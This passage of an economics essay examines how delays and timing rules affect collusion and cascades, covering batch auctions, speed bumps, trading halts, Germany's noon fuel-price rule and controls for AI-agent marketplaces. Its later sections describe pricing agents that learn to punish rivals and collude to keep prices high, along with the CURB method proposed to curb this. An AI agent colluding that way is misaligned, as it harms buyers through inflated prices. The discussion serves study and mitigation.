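Few cartels are this short-lived. If the five shops expected to compete for years, with an effective discount rate of 10% a year, the same calculation would give a limit of 2.2 years, so a daily or weekly rule would not break the cartel.

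Now suppose two suppliers give their customers private discounts, so neither sees the other's prices. Both see how many customers switched supplier each week, but not in which direction. About four switch each week if both suppliers keep to a secret agreement, and eight if one cheats. Keeping to the agreement earns each supplier $1,000 a week, and cheating brings in an extra $1,200.

Suppose first that the count is live and the suppliers can change their discounts every second. They have to treat each single switch as possible evidence of cheating. Cheating only doubles the chance of a switch, so ℓ, the ratio that measures the strength of the evidence, is about 2. By the earlier formula, the agreement is worth 1,000 − 1,200/(2 − 1), or −$200 a week, so it can't last.

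If a regulator makes them fix their discounts for a week at a time, they can wait for a week with ten or more switches. Such a week has a 0.8% chance if both are honest and a 28% chance if one cheats, so ℓ is about 35. The rule therefore makes a cartel possible, and the agreement is worth $965 a week.

So before imposing a delay, a regulator needs to know what the sellers can see of each other and how long they expect to compete. A delay that ends collusion between the toy sellers would also end harmless cooperation between two agents with an equally short relationship and an equally large temptation to defect.

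### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to end the race for speed on stock exchanges. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as 100 milliseconds, and then finds the single price at which supply meets demand. Everyone who trades gets that price, and it doesn't matter whose order came first within the batch.

In the earlier example, a share on offer at $10.00 is suddenly worth $10.10. In a batch auction, the firm that made the offer usually has time to cancel it. If the firm is 0.1 milliseconds slower than its rivals, the delay matters only when the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of a batch, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, the snipers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.10 and gives most of the gain to the firm that made the offer.

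Batches this short would have little effect on collusion, since traders could still punish a cheat within a fraction of a second. They would also do little against a cascade, because ten rounds a second is far too fast for a pension fund that needs five minutes to decide whether to buy.

There is little evidence from real exchanges. Aquilina and his coauthors estimated how much investors would save if the races ended, but they didn't test a batch auction. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batches every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, the exchange company Cboe has run auctions of up to 100 milliseconds since 2015. They operate alongside continuous markets and handle a small share of trading, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a whole market switched.

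### Speed bumps

A speed bump keeps trading continuous but briefly delays some messages. The best known is at IEX, an American exchange that sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable to delay them by 350 microseconds.

Delaying everyone equally doesn't end a race, because the fastest firm still arrives first. IEX's delay protects orders that automatically follow the market price, but not ordinary quotes. The exchange itself isn't delayed, so it can update the price-following orders while a sniper's order is still in the cable.

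TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, went further in 2015. It delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted firms that were only posting quotes, so they could cancel their quotes before a sniper reached them. In the earlier example with five trading firms, this would reduce the chance of sniping from 80% to zero, and competition would then remove the spread.

Researchers disagree about the delay's effects in practice. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that it helped firms that posted quotes on Alpha but made trading worse in the Canadian market as a whole. Investors often split large orders between exchanges, and when the first part trades elsewhere, the delay gives firms on Alpha time to withdraw their quotes before the rest arrives. But a 2018 study by Bank of Canada researchers found no effect on trading costs across the market.

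A delay like Alpha's protects a firm from snipers by making it easier for the firm to back out of its offer, but the firm can also back out on honest investors. In a crash, the delay could help market makers leave before sellers reach them. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay of four milliseconds proposed for one of Cboe's American exchanges.

### Trading halts and price bands

Halts are the best form of delay for stopping cascades, because they can last long enough for people to act. In the earlier flash-crash calculation with k = 1.1 and a round every ten seconds, the price fell 18% in the five minutes before new buyers arrived. A halt triggered by a 1% fall would have stopped the decline after 70 seconds, at about 1.1%, and the buyers could have arrived during the pause.

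A pause can also help market makers who want to stay but fear that the others will leave. They can check the news and see who is still posting offers before they risk money.

However, traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose k is normally 0.9, so that an initial fall of 0.1% never grows beyond 1%, and the exchange halts trading after a 2% fall. If fear of the halt makes people sell a fifth more in each round, k rises to 1.08. The price then falls 2% in about two minutes, triggering a halt that would not otherwise have happened.

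China may have seen this in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, shares took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, but the loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Three days later, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

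American limits are further apart. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again if it falls by 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market, although the exchanges were judging their own rule.

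Since the 2010 crash, American exchanges have also used price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This rules out sales at one cent, but pausing one share while others keep trading causes other problems. On 24 August 2015, there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. A market maker can't easily price a fund, or protect itself against a loss on it, when some of the shares in that fund aren't trading.

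Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied pauses in the trading of individual shares on Nasdaq. They found that prices absorbed new information during a pause, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive. A pause may therefore make prices more accurate without calming traders.

### Limits on price changes

For ordinary goods, a regulator can limit how often sellers change their prices. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein propose this mainly to stop fast sellers from raising prices, which they can do even without colluding. All sellers in an affected market would set their prices at the same time, such as once a day or once a week. In the earlier example with one fast and one slow seller, this would bring both prices back down to $10.

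MacKay and Weinstein suspect that one price change a day would suit many consumer products. Ride-hailing companies, whose demand rises predictably at rush hour, could set a timetable of prices in advance. If the periods between changes are long enough, sellers would also need large, abrupt price cuts to punish each other, which regulators could spot more easily than constant small adjustments.

Sellers would respond more slowly to sudden shortages, and regulators would have to choose the right markets and the right frequency. The rule would also discourage investment in faster pricing software, but this doesn't trouble MacKay and Weinstein, who consider such software "extractive innovation", which moves money from buyers to sellers.

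A rule about timing can also help sellers coordinate, since it gives them a common moment to raise prices. Where repricing programs undercut each other, slowing them down can hurt buyers, as in the price cycle described earlier.

Their other proposal is to bar pricing programs from using rivals' prices. Sellers could then change their prices whenever they liked, but not in response to each other. Regulators would probably have to inspect the software to enforce this, and sellers who know less about the competition might charge more. MacKay and Weinstein therefore prefer to limit timing, which is easier to check. They also mention a proposal by the legal scholar Michal Gal to freeze the price of one colluding seller, so that its rivals could undercut it without fear of retaliation.

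### Fuel prices in Australia, Austria and Germany

Western Australia's FuelWatch programme is close to MacKay and Weinstein's first proposal. Petrol stations have to tell the regulator by 2 p.m. each day what they will charge the next day, and then keep that price for 24 hours from 6 a.m.

One study that MacKay and Weinstein cite found no significant effect on prices. Another, by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, found that margins later rose substantially. In their account, the largest firms used price leadership and experiments to teach the others a regular pattern of increases. We'd expect this from the calculation for long-lived cartels, since a one-day delay matters little to companies that will compete for decades, and FuelWatch gives them an exact record of each other's prices.

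Austria's rule is different because it restricts only increases. Since 2011, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Two experimental studies predicted that the rule would raise prices, but a study of actual prices found that they fell.

Germany adopted a similar rule on 1 April 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices. The Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, noted in its paper on the bill that the Federal Cartel Office was worried about how often stations changed their prices. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. The table combines their results with figures from the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions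 in parliament:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes per station per day | 20–22 | 6–7 |
| Price peaks per day | 7–8 | 1 |
| Petrol margin | – | 5–6 cents a litre higher |
| Diesel margin | – | no clear change |

With VAT, the higher margin adds roughly €3 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* reaches a similar result with a different method, finding that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents and diesel prices didn't noticeably change.

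The rule may not fully explain the increase. It applied to every station at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison, and the period included Easter and an energy crisis. The increase may also have been temporary. According to the Bundesregierung, the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April and peaked again on 8 April, but then fell to about its late March level. Still, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported in September that the hoped-for lower prices hadn't come.

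One plausible reason a limit on increases could raise prices is that it makes starting high safer. A station that sets its noon price too high can lower it within minutes, while one that sets it too low has to wait a day to raise it.

The other is that the rule makes undercutting riskier. Suppose two stations each sell 250 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents. If one cuts its price by a cent, it gets all the customers for the five minutes until the other matches it. It gains €1.67 in that time, but then earns €2.50 an hour less than before. If both stations can raise their prices again after an hour, the cut costs the first station little. If the cut comes at 1 p.m. and they have to wait until noon the next day, it could cost €57. The rule doesn't slow the punishment for a price cut, and it makes the effects last longer.

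This didn't end competition, since German stations still cut their prices five or six times a day. Prices are now lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon. Drivers who can choose when to fill up may benefit, while those who need petrol in the afternoon pay more. According to Tageblatt's *ADAC* (2026), the motoring club ADAC found that the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices had never been larger.

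Even a simple timing rule takes some work to enforce. In the first month, under 3% of price changes broke the rule. Most of these violations occurred within half an hour of noon, and the Bundesregierung partly attributes them to technical problems. In July, Funk (2026) reported in *Gegen 12-Uhr Regel verstoßen* that many stations were ignoring the rule and that a German state had issued the first penalties.

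About two-thirds of the independent stations in an industry survey wanted to abolish the rule, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). This is odd if the rule raised their profits. Jung and colleagues had found that margins rose slightly more at small brands than at large ones. Perhaps the early gains had faded by August. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported that the state of Schleswig-Holstein took the matter to the Bundesrat, which represents the states, in September. The law requires an evaluation after one year.

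The economist Justus Haucap, who worked on the study with Jung, made a different suggestion to parliament, to let price-comparison apps show drivers only the cheapest stations. Austria already publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations. Stations then compete for a place on the list, so a price cut wins more customers. In the formula for cooperation, this raises g, the gain from cheating on a cartel, without slowing anyone down.

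### Discouraging retaliation instead of speed

It may also be possible to stop pricing agents from learning to punish each other. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proposes a method called CURB, which measures how differently an agent behaves after a rival's price cut and reduces the agent's reward in proportion to that difference.

For example, suppose an agent charges either $1.80 or $1.50. It charges $1.80 with a probability of 90% if its rival has kept its price high, and 20% if its rival has cut it. The measure is half the sum of the changes in the two probabilities, ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the agent loses 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 per round. In the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used, full collusion raises each seller's profit by only about 0.11 per round, so this punishment isn't worth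 learning.

An agent could avoid the penalty by charging the monopoly price whatever its rival does. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad happens, to encourage undercutting. With two Q-learning agents, profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly) fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, the penalty had to be stronger.

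Sivachandran and Paleja also trained agents on a simulated platform that favoured cheaper sellers when choosing which one to show buyers, much as Haucap suggests for petrol. Training with two versions of this rule lowered the score to 0.07 and 0.04, even though the researchers tested the agents without it.

The mathematical guarantee for CURB covers only two players and only collusion that depends on punishment. It doesn't cover agents that keep prices high without watching each other, like those in the experiments by Arslan and colleagues. Sellers who profit from collusion have no reason to install CURB, so a regulator would have to require it and inspect the software. The penalty could discourage useful cooperation, since tit-for-tat also depends on responding to a partner's last move. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest defining which moves count as cheating so that the penalty applies only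 where cooperation harms others.

### Pauses and rate limits for AI agents

Designers of marketplaces for AI agents have begun to borrow these ideas. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers, among other controls, for markets where many agents trade. Kohli's proposed trading limits for agents that manage savings serve a similar purpose. These are designs and simulations, so the best evidence on how such rules work in practice still comes from exchanges and petrol stations.

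A typical rate limit gives each agent an allowance that refills over time, such as ten payments at once and then one more every six seconds. This reduces the damage a faulty agent can do before someone fixes it. In the earlier example, an agent limited to one move a minute could defect only ten times during the ten-minute fix, instead of 60,000. But the limit has to apply to the owner, or the owner can get around it by running more copies of the agent.

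Rate limits can also make quick punishment useful where it otherwise isn't. In the earlier example of a shared account, an agent whose relationship was worth $10 would steal $11 if it could take everything in one transfer. If the account allows withdrawals of only $5 an hour and the partner can freeze it within a minute, the thief gets about 8 cents. This works only if the limit applies to withdrawals and not to freezes, because a marketplace that slowed every action equally would also give the thief more time.

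Batching offers could help shopping agents that accept the first offer they receive. A marketplace could collect sellers' offers for a minute, then deliver them together in random order. Sellers would gain nothing by answering in one second instead of fifty, and their agents would have time to check their stock and work out a better price. When several agents want the last hotel room, the hotel could collect requests for ten seconds and then hold a lottery or an auction.

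How much a delay affects users depends on where it is added. If two agents need 20 minutes to exchange forty messages, a one-minute wait before every message would extend the negotiation to an hour. A single one-minute wait before payment would extend it to 21 minutes. Even that wait may be too long for someone who needs a taxi or has to stop a fraudulent payment.

Another option is to let agents act immediately but allow people to undo the result. Alan Chan and colleagues propose such "rollbacks" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). With rollbacks, a buyer doesn't have to wait, but the seller can't fully rely on the sale until the cancellation period ends.
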